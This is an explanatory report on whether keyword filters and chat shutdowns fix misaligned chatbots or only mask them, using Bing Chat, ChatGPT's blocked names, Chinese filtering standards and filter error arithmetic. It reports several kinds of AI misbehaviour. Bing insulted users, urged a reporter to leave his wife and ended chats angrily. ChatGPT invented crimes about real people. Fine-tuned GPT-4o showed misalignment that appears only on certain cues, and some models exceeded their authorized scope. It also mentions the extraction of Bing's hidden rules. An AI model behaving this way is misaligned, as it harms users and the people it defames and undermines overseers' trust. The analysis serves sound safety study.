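# Do keyword-triggered conversation shutdowns fix misaligned chatbot behavior or only hide it?

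## What fixing a chatbot means, as opposed to hiding its faults

A keyword shutdown is a rule that stops a chatbot's reply, or closes the whole conversation, when a listed word or topic appears. The rule is separate from the language model that writes the replies. Companies add such rules after a chatbot behaves in ways they did not intend. Microsoft appeared to do this with Bing Chat, which stopped replying when a user mentioned the word "feelings", according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* (2023).

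Suppose a railway company runs a chatbot that answers questions about tickets, and users discover that it insults them when they ask about its feelings. The company tests it with 100 such questions and gets insults in reply to 30. It then adds a rule that closes the chat with a polite notice if a user's message contains the word "feelings". The complaints stop. Whether the company has fixed the chatbot or only hidden the fault depends partly on what counts as "the chatbot".

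### How a reply comes about

A chatbot is built around a language model, a large network of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between the units. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the text better. Developers then train it further, for example towards replies that human raters liked. After that, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

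When a user writes a message, the model processes the context, which is the text of the conversation so far. The context usually also includes instructions that the company has written and the user does not see. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, a word or part of a word. The software picks one piece, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The same weights can therefore produce a courteous reply in one context and an insult in another.

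*EigenBench* (2025) measured how much the context and the model each contribute. It tested five models under five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and computed a "trust score" for each of the 25 combinations. The persona prompt, which is part of the context, explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the model explained the other 21%. More or less extreme personas would presumably have changed that split, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that some of the model's influence persisted across the prompts.

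The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and other components. A filter is one such component. It can screen the user's message before the model processes it, or the model's reply before the user sees it. Some filters are blocklists of words, phrases, names or topics. Others are classifiers, which are separate models trained to label text as allowed or not allowed. Neither kind changes the weights of the model it screens.

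### Dispositions, and glass in packing

A model's disposition is how it tends to respond across situations, including those where no filter intervenes. Its visible behavior is what users read. Philosophers have long debated a similar distinction, and their stock example is a glass that is fragile even if it never breaks.

In the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. But a glass wrapped in packing material would survive being struck, and most people would still call it fragile. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird used this case against the simple analysis. The packing "masks" the fragility by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the breakage, without changing the glass itself.

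The philosophers Choi and Gundersen disagree. They hold that the packed glass no longer has the disposition to break when struck, only a narrower one to break when struck without the packing. Critics answer that a thing's dispositions depend only on what the thing is like in itself. An exact duplicate of the glass, standing bare on a table, plainly has the disposition to break, so on this view the packed one must have it too. The duplicate glass is a thought experiment, but duplicating a language model is routine, since anyone who holds the weights can copy them and run the copy without the filter.

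The comparison with the glass is inexact in one respect. A filter that screens replies acts only after the model has produced the insult, which is more like a glass that has already broken inside its box. If the filter instead closes the chat before the model processes the message, the glass was never struck.

That second case makes the fault hard to see from records. *On Dispositional Masks* calls this the actuality problem. Bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass, so what actually happens cannot by itself show whether the fragility is masked. Similarly, we would expect a month of railway chats without an insult from either a fixed model or an unchanged model behind a good rule. Questioning the model about itself is a poor substitute for testing it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a considerable gap between models'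 questionnaire answers about their values and their behavior when they advise users.

A chatbot can be misaligned without bearing anyone ill will. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them, but it leaves open whether they really have beliefs. Attributing a disposition to a model can likewise be just a prediction about its outputs. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats misalignment as a propensity, a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. But it defines alignment as a propensity of a model *or* a system, so it doesn't settle which of the two to test.

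### Four places where a measure can act

The railway company could have trained the model further on polite answers, which would change the weights. It could also have added a hidden instruction to stay courteous when users ask about the chatbot's inner life, which would change the context of each conversation but not the weights. The rule it chose instead changes the text that users see. A measure can also act directly on the harm done to people. For example, a prominent link to a human agent might spare users some distress without making insults less frequent.

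Whether the "feelings" rule works depends on whether we look at the model's weights, the conversation, or what appears on the screen. The rule doesn't change the weights, so the tendency to insult remains. Closing a chat does discard a conversation that may already have been going badly, so its contents can't influence the next reply, but a new chat starts with the same weights. On the screen, the rule works well for messages that contain the listed word, but not for "do you ever get sad?", which doesn't contain it.

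How much harm a shutdown does depends on who was writing. Someone who was teasing the chatbot loses very little. Someone who wrote "I need a ticket to my father's funeral, sorry, my feelings are all over the place" is cut off without getting the ticket. The company will record a success if it counts insults, but may not if it counts the people it has treated badly.

### When a measure counts as a fix

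In this report, a measure fixes a chatbot's fault if the fault stays rare when the keyword filter is off, when the wording changes, and when the situation is new. If the fault returns under any of these conditions, the measure has only hidden it.

For the railway chatbot, this means switching the rule off and asking the hundred questions again. It also means asking about moods and sadness, or asking in Polish, and running the same model in a quite different job, such as homework tutor, to look for insults there. "Rare" has to mean rare compared with the original 30 in 100, since hardly any model has a rate of exactly zero on everything, and a drop to 10 in 100 across all the tests would be a partial fix. A clear return of the fault in one kind of test is enough to show that it was hidden, but a long run of clean results only supports a fix and doesn't prove it.

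Even if a fault doesn't appear with the filter off, it is worth testing other wordings and situations, because the fault may return. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests this. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. When they changed a remark about boredom on a road trip to boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

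A different training mix, with 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, gave higher rates of misaligned answers. Without special instructions, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, but they rose to 22.3% and 31.2% when the models were told to answer inside a coding template. The researchers call misaligned behavior that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues conditional misalignment. They describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and the rates are weak evidence of how common the pattern is in commercial chatbots. Still, the harmless training data hid part of the fault by changing the model's weights, with no filter involved, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee a fix.

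A rule that only screens text cannot pass the test with the filter off, because turning off the filter removes the whole measure. A keyword shutdown alone therefore hides faults by definition. It remains open whether shutdowns also affect the model in some other way, for instance when developers use the filter's results in training, and whether hiding a fault is good enough.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

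If the aim is to hide the chatbot's faults, it matters how well the filter does this and how much else it blocks. Suppose the railway company has staff review 1,000 messages, mark as harmful those that would draw an insult from the unfiltered model, and compare their marks with the filter's decisions.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
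| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate, or underblocking, is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false positive rate, or overblocking, is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

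So a filter that wrongly blocks only one harmless message in twenty can still be wrong in three of every four shutdowns. The reason is the low base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *FNR* for the false negative rate and *FPR* for the false positive rate,

precision = (1 − *FNR*) × *b* / [(1 − *FNR*) × *b* + *FPR* × (1 − *b*)].

If the base rate rises to 20% and the filter stays the same, it blocks 160 harmful messages and 40 harmless ones, so its precision is 80%. A precision figure from a test set full of abuse is therefore little help in predicting the filter's precision on a ticket service where abuse is rare. The same applies to a school's web filter or an email spam filter. All four quantities describe messages and the filter's decisions about them, so a filter could score perfectly on every one without changing the model's disposition.

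### Is hiding enough?

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering judges a system in its context of use, which they call downstream safety. Work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at what a model might do apart from any particular application, which they call upstream safety. The argument that a filter is enough takes the downstream view. People talk to a deployed system, not to bare weights, so if the system does not insult them, no one has been insulted, whatever the model would have produced in another setting. Nearly any model will produce something nasty in some context, so on this view it makes little sense to spend money fixing a disposition that appears only under conditions that never arise.

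Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email whose malicious part sits behind a link. The model that writes the email has no access to the linked page, so it could refuse phishing only by refusing to write emails. They say the argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse, such as toxicity, and an unprovoked insult is closer to those. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that some safety measures do belong in the model.

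Narayanan and Kapoor extend their view to misaligned models in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect many of the defences to be downstream of the model. They also rely on testing during development and on examining the model's internals, so they are arguing for several layers of defence, and a filter would be one of them.

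People who regard a hidden disposition as a continuing risk point out that a keyword filter contains only the words someone thought of, and users will write others. They add that a clean record removes pressure to investigate further, and that the people most reassured by it may be the ones who decide where to use the model next. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on Aristotle's distinction between a merely continent person, who does the right thing against a contrary inclination, and a virtuous person, who has no such inclination to overcome. The two can act identically for years. Zare concludes that approved outputs alone cannot establish alignment, and asks for evidence that dispositions hold up under disturbance, in new situations and when incentives change. This standard of proof does not show that a model which insults people about feelings will misbehave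 elsewhere, and the risk is much smaller if the fault is confined to one topic.

Much of the disagreement is about how often the fault gets past the filter and whether the model will ever run without the filter. The railway company may be able to keep its rule in place on one ticket service indefinitely. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't control whether the filter stays in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall the copies and that users can remove the safeguards.

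## How a keyword shutdown works, from the matched word to the closed chat

A keyword shutdown can be a very short program that runs before the language model, after it, or both. It cleans up the text, compares it with a blocklist, and then passes the text on or closes the chat. Most errors happen in the comparison, because the program matches letters regardless of what the writer meant.

Suppose the railway company notices that "do you ever get sad?" gets past its rule on "feelings". It adds "sad" and "feeling" to the list. The program might then look like this:

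```
LISTED = ["sad", "feeling", "feelings"]
NOTICE = "This chat has ended. Please start a new one."

function match(text):
    text = lower_case(text)
    text = replace_punctuation_with_spaces(text)
    for term in LISTED:
        if text contains term: return true
    return false

when the user sends a message:
    if chat.locked: do nothing
    else if match(message): show NOTICE; chat.locked = true
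    else:
        reply = model(context + message)
        if match(reply): show NOTICE; chat.locked = true
        else: show reply
```

### Cleaning and matching

The cleaning step is needed because a computer treats "Feelings" and "FEELINGS" as different strings of characters. More thorough programs also remove accents, turn a zero back into the letter o, or delete spaces so that "s a d" counts as "sad". Each of these steps catches more disguised words but also creates new false matches. For example, "Is Paris a day trip?" becomes "isparisadaytrip", which contains "sad".

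Suppose a customer writes, "I have a feeling the saddle won't fit on the luggage rack." The program converts the message to lower case, replaces the apostrophe and the full stop with spaces, and searches for "sad". It finds those letters at the start of "saddle" and closes the chat before the model processes the message.

The company's programmer fixes this by splitting messages into words and comparing only whole words, so "saddle" no longer matches. But the customer also wrote "feeling", meaning a hunch about a luggage rack, and the program closes the chat again when it checks that term, because whole-word matching doesn't distinguish between a word's meanings.

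The programmer could instead match a pattern, such as "you" followed within four words by "feel", "feeling", "feelings" or "sad". The word "saddle" alone would no longer trigger a shutdown, but the question "would you feel safe leaving a saddle on the rack?" would.

A topic classifier instead scores the whole message, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to concern the chatbot's inner life. The company chooses the score above which the chat closes. Here is how the four methods would handle three messages, though the classifier's results are guesses because they would depend on its training.

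| Method | "I have a feeling the saddle won't fit on the luggage rack." | "Do you ever get sad?" | "What is it like to be you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | closes ("sad" in "saddle") | closes | passes |
| Whole word | closes ("feeling") | closes | passes |
| Pattern with "you" | passes | closes | passes |
| Topic classifier | probably passes | probably closes | probably closes |

If a word list closes a chat by mistake, staff can look up the entry responsible and delete it in a minute. A classifier has no such entry, so when it wrongly closes a chat, the company has to retrain it or change its threshold for closing chats. Changing the threshold also changes the results for many other messages. But a classifier can recognize questions that nobody thought to list.

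### Before the model, after it, or both

Screening the user's message takes little computing power and prevents the model from generating the insult. But it requires guessing how the model would have replied. In the railway company's test, the model answered 70 of the 100 questions about feelings without an insult, and a rule that screens the user's message would close those chats too.

Screening the model's reply avoids having to predict it from the customer's message, and it can catch an insult that followed an ordinary message. But it can also close the chat over a word the customer never typed. If a customer asks about riding equipment and the model answers that saddles go in coach B, a program that looks for "sad" inside longer words will close the chat.

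Timing is also a problem, because chatbots usually display a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. If the filter waits for the complete reply, the user has to wait too. If it checks the text as it appears, the user may have read half the reply before the listed word turns up. ChatGPT, for example, has broken off replies midway when they reached certain people's names.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) locates the filters in five Chinese chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 the researchers asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions, five times each in English and in two Chinese scripts. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and what the company's server sent to the browser. All five services blocked some messages before the model answered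 and some replies after the model had begun. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after a web search had returned results but before the model answered.

The two records sometimes differed greatly. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing only a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sometimes displayed a reply briefly before replacing it with an error message.

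When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the user's message, they blocked the same questions in all five runs, but blocks on replies were much less consistent. Across the services, 349 questions had a reply blocked at least once, and only 29 of those had one blocked in every run. A fixed filter would produce this difference, because the question is the same text in each run but the reply's wording varies. DeepSeek's filter was more consistent on "Who is the leader of China?", removing the answer in at least four of five runs in each language, presumably because the question is hard to answer without the leader's name.

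Qwen also blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but usually answered them when they were asked in Chinese. This could be because its staff compiled a separate word list for each language, though classifiers can also work unevenly across languages. These services filter for political content, so the amount they block doesn't indicate how much a railway chatbot would block. The point about consistency should also apply to any filter that always gives the same result for the same text.

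### What happens after a match

The mildest response is a warning. In some of the chats that Ablove and colleagues recorded, Qwen showed a brief notice but left the reply on the screen, and the user could continue. A stronger response is to replace the reply with a canned answer. The program can also lock the conversation, as the railway company's does, so that the user has to start again.

After a canned answer, the earlier conversation can remain in the context and influence the model's next reply. Locking the chat and starting a new one clears that context, as does a turn limit, which ends every conversation after a fixed number of exchanges. A turn limit needs no blocklist and applies regardless of topic.

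A model can also decline a request in its own words. It produces the refusal like any other reply, so the wording varies and can refer to what the user asked. The conversation usually continues, and the user can explain that the message was about luggage. But refusals are less dependable than a program that compares strings. Ablove and colleagues say this is why Chinese providers, which have legal duties to meet, add filters outside the model.

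In some systems, the model itself decides when to end the chat. *Microsoft GitHub Copilot Chat's confidential system prompt* reproduces a programming assistant's hidden instructions, including an order to stop replying and end the conversation if it disagrees with the user. How reliably the model follows that rule depends on its training. Anthropic has also given some Claude models the ability to end a chat.

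Users often can't tell these cases apart. Doubao displayed its filter's notice, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", where an answer would normally appear. DeepSeek's screen didn't show whether a filter or the model had refused, so the researchers had to read the server's messages to find out.

Another way to tell whether a behavior comes from a filter or from training is to look at related models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model avoids politically charged questions across languages, and that models distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs) do too. A filter on DeepSeek's servers would not carry over to a distilled model, so the paper infers that at least part of the behavior came from training. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a distilled model could also learn to imitate a filter's notices if they were in its training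 text.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, internally code-named Sydney, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. It combined web search with a language model from OpenAI. Within days, hostile replies began to circulate, including one that compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the columnist Kevin Roose wrote that the chatbot declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. *Bing Unbound* recounts a reply to a reporter from The Verge in which Bing claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced another reply on his blog, which included the line "You have not been a good user" and offered the user a choice between apologizing, dropping the argument and starting a new conversation.

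About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft said this happened because long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

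On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and clearing the context after each session would keep the model from getting confused. If long conversations bring out the hostility, discarding each one early should prevent much of it, whatever the topic.

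The following week, a Bloomberg reporter came across endings that the turn limit didn't seem to explain, according to her account in The Star. After she thanked Bing for being cheerful, it offered some follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When she clicked on that one, Bing displayed "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", with a request for patience. She asked whether she had said something wrong and got several blank responses. At another point she asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney as a pretend name. It answered that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and added, "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

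Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft "appeared to have implemented" new restrictions on prompts that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney". The South China Morning Post ran the same story as *Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*, with a summary that omitted "appeared" and presented the restrictions as fact. Microsoft's spokesperson confirmed only that the company had updated the service several times and would keep adjusting its "techniques and limits". The keyword rule is therefore the reporter's inference, which the story supports with just two closed chats.

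The details don't fit a simple word list very well. The question that ended the first chat contained "feel", not "feelings", so a rule that matched only "feelings" would have missed it. An entry for "feel", a looser pattern or a topic classifier would each have caught it. The filter may instead have reacted to a reply the model drafted but the reporter never saw. The blank responses suggest a lock in the software, since a model that had only declined one question would normally have answered the next.

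The goodbye in the Sydney chat has different wording and responds to what she had asked, so it looks more like the model's own text. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reports that Microsoft had confirmed the authenticity of a set of hidden rules that users extracted from Bing, including one against disclosing the name Sydney. Before the new restrictions, TechRadar had also seen Bing angrily end chats when users questioned its answers, so a closed chat isn't in itself evidence of a filter.

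Microsoft's *The new Bing*, an April 2023 account of the safeguards, describes hidden instructions to the model and classifiers that flag queries, prompts and replies. After a flag, the system could withhold the reply, steer the user to another topic or send the user to ordinary search. The document also mentions "content filters", which could include word lists. On this evidence, a topic classifier or a loose pattern, working alongside hidden instructions, seems likelier than a list containing the word "feelings". Researchers could have partly tested this by sending "what are the general feelings about this hotel?" and "what is it like to be you?" many times each, in new chats, and recording which chats Bing closed.

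Whatever the trigger was, it also closed harmless chats. On 22 February, the user DaleRoss complained in *Conversation Stoppers* (2023) that asking Bing to explain "the new Bing Chat feature" had ended the conversation and used up one of his turns. In April, Microsoft acknowledged in its *Bing Preview Release Notes* that messages sometimes caused Bing to end conversations unnecessarily, and said this should now happen less often. Later that month, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin reported cutting the "most egregious category" of such endings by more than a factor of three, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat rolls out another big disengagement rate improvement update* (2023). That ratio doesn't show how many unnecessary endings remained.

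Microsoft also loosened the turn limit, from five turns to six within a week and to eight by early March, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported. A later edition of the *Bing Preview Release Notes* announced an increase to 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day. Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so by then the company must have been relying on something other than short conversations to control the tone.

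### China's keyword libraries and refusal tests

Microsoft could decide for itself what Bing's filters should catch. In China, where keyword filtering of the internet long predates chatbots, official standards set out what a chatbot's keyword list should cover and how often the chatbot may refuse to answer. The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the first version under the number TC260-003: TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed it and took effect on 1 November 2025. The main figures in State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the new text is titled, are the same as in the 2024 version:

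| Subject | Figure |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | at least 10,000 keywords, with updates at least once a week |
| Each of 8 risks to "socialist core values", such as separatism, terrorism or obscenity | at least 200 keywords |
| Each of 9 kinds of discrimination | at least 100 keywords |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 in the bank; it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
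| Questions the model should not refuse | at least 500 in the bank; it may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Test of generated content | at least 2,000 questions in the bank; at least 90% of sampled outputs free of the listed risks |

The minimums for the separate topics add up to only 2,500 keywords, so providers have a free hand with most of the list.

Under the two refusal limits, with samples of 300 questions each, a service may wrongly answer at most 15 questions in one test and wrongly refuse at most 15 in the other. A chatbot that refused everything would do perfectly on the first test and fail the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. They share much of their vocabulary with the forbidden topics, so a rule that closed the chat at every mention of ethnicity would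 probably fail the second test.

A service that passes could still be wrong in most of its refusals. If a service were exactly at both limits and should refuse 2% of the messages it receives, the same base rate as in the railway example, its precision (the share of its refusals that are correct) would be only about 28%. Its real precision would probably be higher, because everyday questions about recipes or homework are easier to tell from forbidden ones than the test questions are.

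The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any other processing, and the 90% requirement applies to that output. A provider therefore can't meet the requirement by having a filter delete bad replies afterwards. The refusal limits also refer to the model, although a tester who used only the public website would have trouble telling the model's refusals from the filter's, as the Doubao example shows.

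It is less clear how binding the figures are. In the 2025 text, the keyword library sizes and refusal percentages appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text requires providers to check users' input with keywords, classifiers and other means, to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously solicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Providers must also announce a rule for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. In 2024 TC260 had set the threshold at three such entries in a row or five in a day, but the new standard leaves the number to the provider. If the model runs on the user's device, the device must have a keyword library to check the replies. CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

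Providers have built very different filters. In the March 2025 tests by Ablove and colleagues, when the 2024 version was current, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions in at least one run, and Doubao blocked 14. Doubao may have relied more on the model itself to refuse or evade questions, which the study did not count as blocks.

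## What a shutdown leaves unchanged in the model

A keyword shutdown doesn't change the model's weights, so in any given context the model is as likely to produce each possible reply as it was before the company added the rule. The rule only determines which replies users see. The counts of blocked questions for Baidu-Chat and Doubao therefore describe the filters and don't show what either model would have written without them.

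### The visible harm rate

The share of messages that lead to a harmful reply on the screen is

visible harm rate = *h* × *m*,

where *h* is the rate at which the model produces harmful replies and *m* is the share of those replies that the filter misses. If the filter stops messages before the model processes them, *h* also counts the harmful replies that the model would have produced. These are the base rate and the false negative rate from the railway company's table, under shorter names.

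In that invented table, *h* is 2% and *m* is 20%, so customers see an insult in reply to 0.4% of their messages. Now suppose a rival railway has no filter but has retrained its chatbot until *h* is 0.4%. Its customers see exactly as many insults. The two chatbots differ only when the wording changes or the filter goes off:

| Invented test | Filtered chatbot (*h* = 2%) | Retrained chatbot, no filter (*h* = 0.4%) |
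|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar wording, filter on | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| New wording, of which the filter misses 90% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Filter off | 2% | 0.4% |

The retrained chatbot's 0.4% in the middle row is based on the assumption that its training generalizes from feelings to moods and sadness, so that it is equally polite about all three.

This comparison is the basic test of a shutdown, and it requires a fair number of messages. With the filter off, the first chatbot would still produce 100 messages without an insult about 13% of the time, and the retrained one about 67% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence of which chatbot we are testing. In 1,000 messages, we would expect about 20 insults from the first and 4 from the retrained one, a large enough difference to tell them apart.

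A company could also retrain the model and keep the filter. If *m* stayed at 20%, the visible rate would be 0.4% × 20% = 0.08%, but retraining could raise *m*. The filter catches insults that come with the word "feelings", and retraining would probably remove those first, because they are the examples that the staff collected. The remaining insults would be less typical. If the filter missed 80% of them, the visible rate would be 0.32%, not much lower than the 0.4% without a filter.

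Developers do report large changes that look like changes in *h*. OpenAI tested how often its models exceed their authorized scope when they face a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But in this comparison, OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra's safeguards were on, the 0% measures *h* × *m*, and *h* could be higher.

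Even a true failure rate of zero would apply only to the situations tested. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Conditional misalignment is one reason to take that warning seriously, because it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

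### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot couldn't say "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, it stopped partway through its answer, erased the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to an account in the AI Incident Database. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the chat then ended and users had to open a new one.

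404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also triggered a shutdown anywhere in a message, even in the middle of a conversation. Users soon found other names that did the same, including those of the CNBC anchor David Faber and the Australian mayor Brian Hood.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the failures to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's Playground, a test site for developers, or in its API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Willison (2024), in a post of the same title commenting on the article, also wrote that the problem affected only the consumer apps.

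Comparing the app with the API is close to an unplanned test of the models with and without the filter. If training had taught the models to avoid these names, we would expect the names to cause problems in the API too. The comparison isn't perfect, because developers choose among several versions of a model and don't get the app's hidden instructions. But a filter explains a fixed error message followed by a closed chat much more easily than either of those differences does.

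OpenAI gave two explanations. In *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (The New York Times, 2024), a spokesman said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI told The Guardian, in a statement quoted by Ars Technica, that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer in early December, but the other names still shut down the chat.

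Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to protect. The New York Times described a Manchester theater professor named David Mayer who had payments frozen and letters blocked in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the name as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case was connected to the tool.

Ars Technica infers that OpenAI blocked the other names because ChatGPT had made up damaging claims about people. This fits Hood and also Turley, about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal and a Washington Post article to go with it. It fits Zittrain less well, since he said he had never asked for a block. And the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, didn't stop the chatbot.

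#### The Hood complaint

Hood's case has the longest record. In April 2023, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), he threatened to sue OpenAI unless it corrected false claims that he had been imprisoned for bribery. Hood had in fact exposed the bribery. In 2005, as chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials.

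He told The Courier that ChatGPT would produce several paragraphs with correct names, dates and places, and then add that he had spent 30 months in jail. He said OpenAI at first ignored his lawyers' letter and later pointed to a disclaimer on its website.

Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Ars Technica writes that OpenAI resolved it in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, while Willison writes that Hood settled out of court. Hood, who is in the best position to know, told The Courier that he dropped the case because he couldn't afford it.

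The Courier also reports that OpenAI changed the newer of two ChatGPT versions so that it described Hood's role correctly, but made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past. If that is right, OpenAI blocked the older version's answer without correcting it.

It's harder to say whether the correction lasted. Wilding wrote in *Test case tanks*, a comment on the end of the case, that "ChatGPT 4.0" no longer delivered the false content. That would be true of either a corrected model or an uncorrected one behind a filter. In December 2024, ChatGPT was still breaking off at Hood's name. OpenAI may have kept the filter as a precaution, forgotten about it, or found that the correction didn't always hold.

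The API results show that the models could write "Brian Hood", but not whether they still made false claims about him. To find out, someone would have had to ask the API the original question a few hundred times and count the answers that said he had gone to prison. Ars Technica, 404 Media and The New York Times report no such count. So we know that the filter sat outside the model and hid whatever the model would have written about these people, but not how much of that was still false.

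#### People who are not on the list

A list of blocked names also doesn't protect anyone who isn't on it. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the invented story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

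In an earlier case, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb argues that blocking the data isn't enough because EU data protection law covers false information that a company processes internally as well as what users see.

By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked who someone was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. Search results change the context, so they can make such an answer less likely even if the weights stay the same. To find out what the model would say on its own, one would have to ask it again with search turned off.

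noyb suspects that the false data may still be in the system. But there may never have been a stored record of the murders to delete. A language model can compose a story like this from scratch, one word at a time, and might accuse Holmen of something else on the next attempt. In that case what remains is a tendency to make things up about people the model knows little about, and OpenAI can't list everyone.

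### What a new chat clears away

Deleting a reply from the screen doesn't change *h*, but ending the conversation can lower it. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so a curt answer can provoke an angry message from the user, which makes a hostile answer more likely, and the exchange can keep escalating. Microsoft gave a similar explanation for Bing Chat's tone in long sessions.

As an invented example, suppose the railway chatbot insults the customer in 0.5% of its first ten replies in a conversation and in 4% of its replies after that. A conversation with twenty replies then contains 0.45 insults on average (10 × 0.5% + 10 × 4%). If the company ends every chat after ten replies, twenty replies are spread over two conversations, which together contain 0.1 insults on average. Insults fall by 78%, even though the model's weights are unchanged and the company uses no word list.

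The model never produces the insults that disappear in this example, so they are not just hidden behind a notice. They would not return if the company switched off its word filter, as long as it kept the ten-reply limit. But this is a partial fix, because the model would still turn nasty if anyone allowed long conversations.

A keyword shutdown provides this benefit less reliably than a fixed limit does, because it clears the context only when a listed word appears. That word may appear in the first message, when there is nothing to clear, or never appear in a conversation that is going badly. The new chat also has to start without information from the old one. Some services save notes about earlier chats and add them to later ones, which may carry over part of the earlier conflict.

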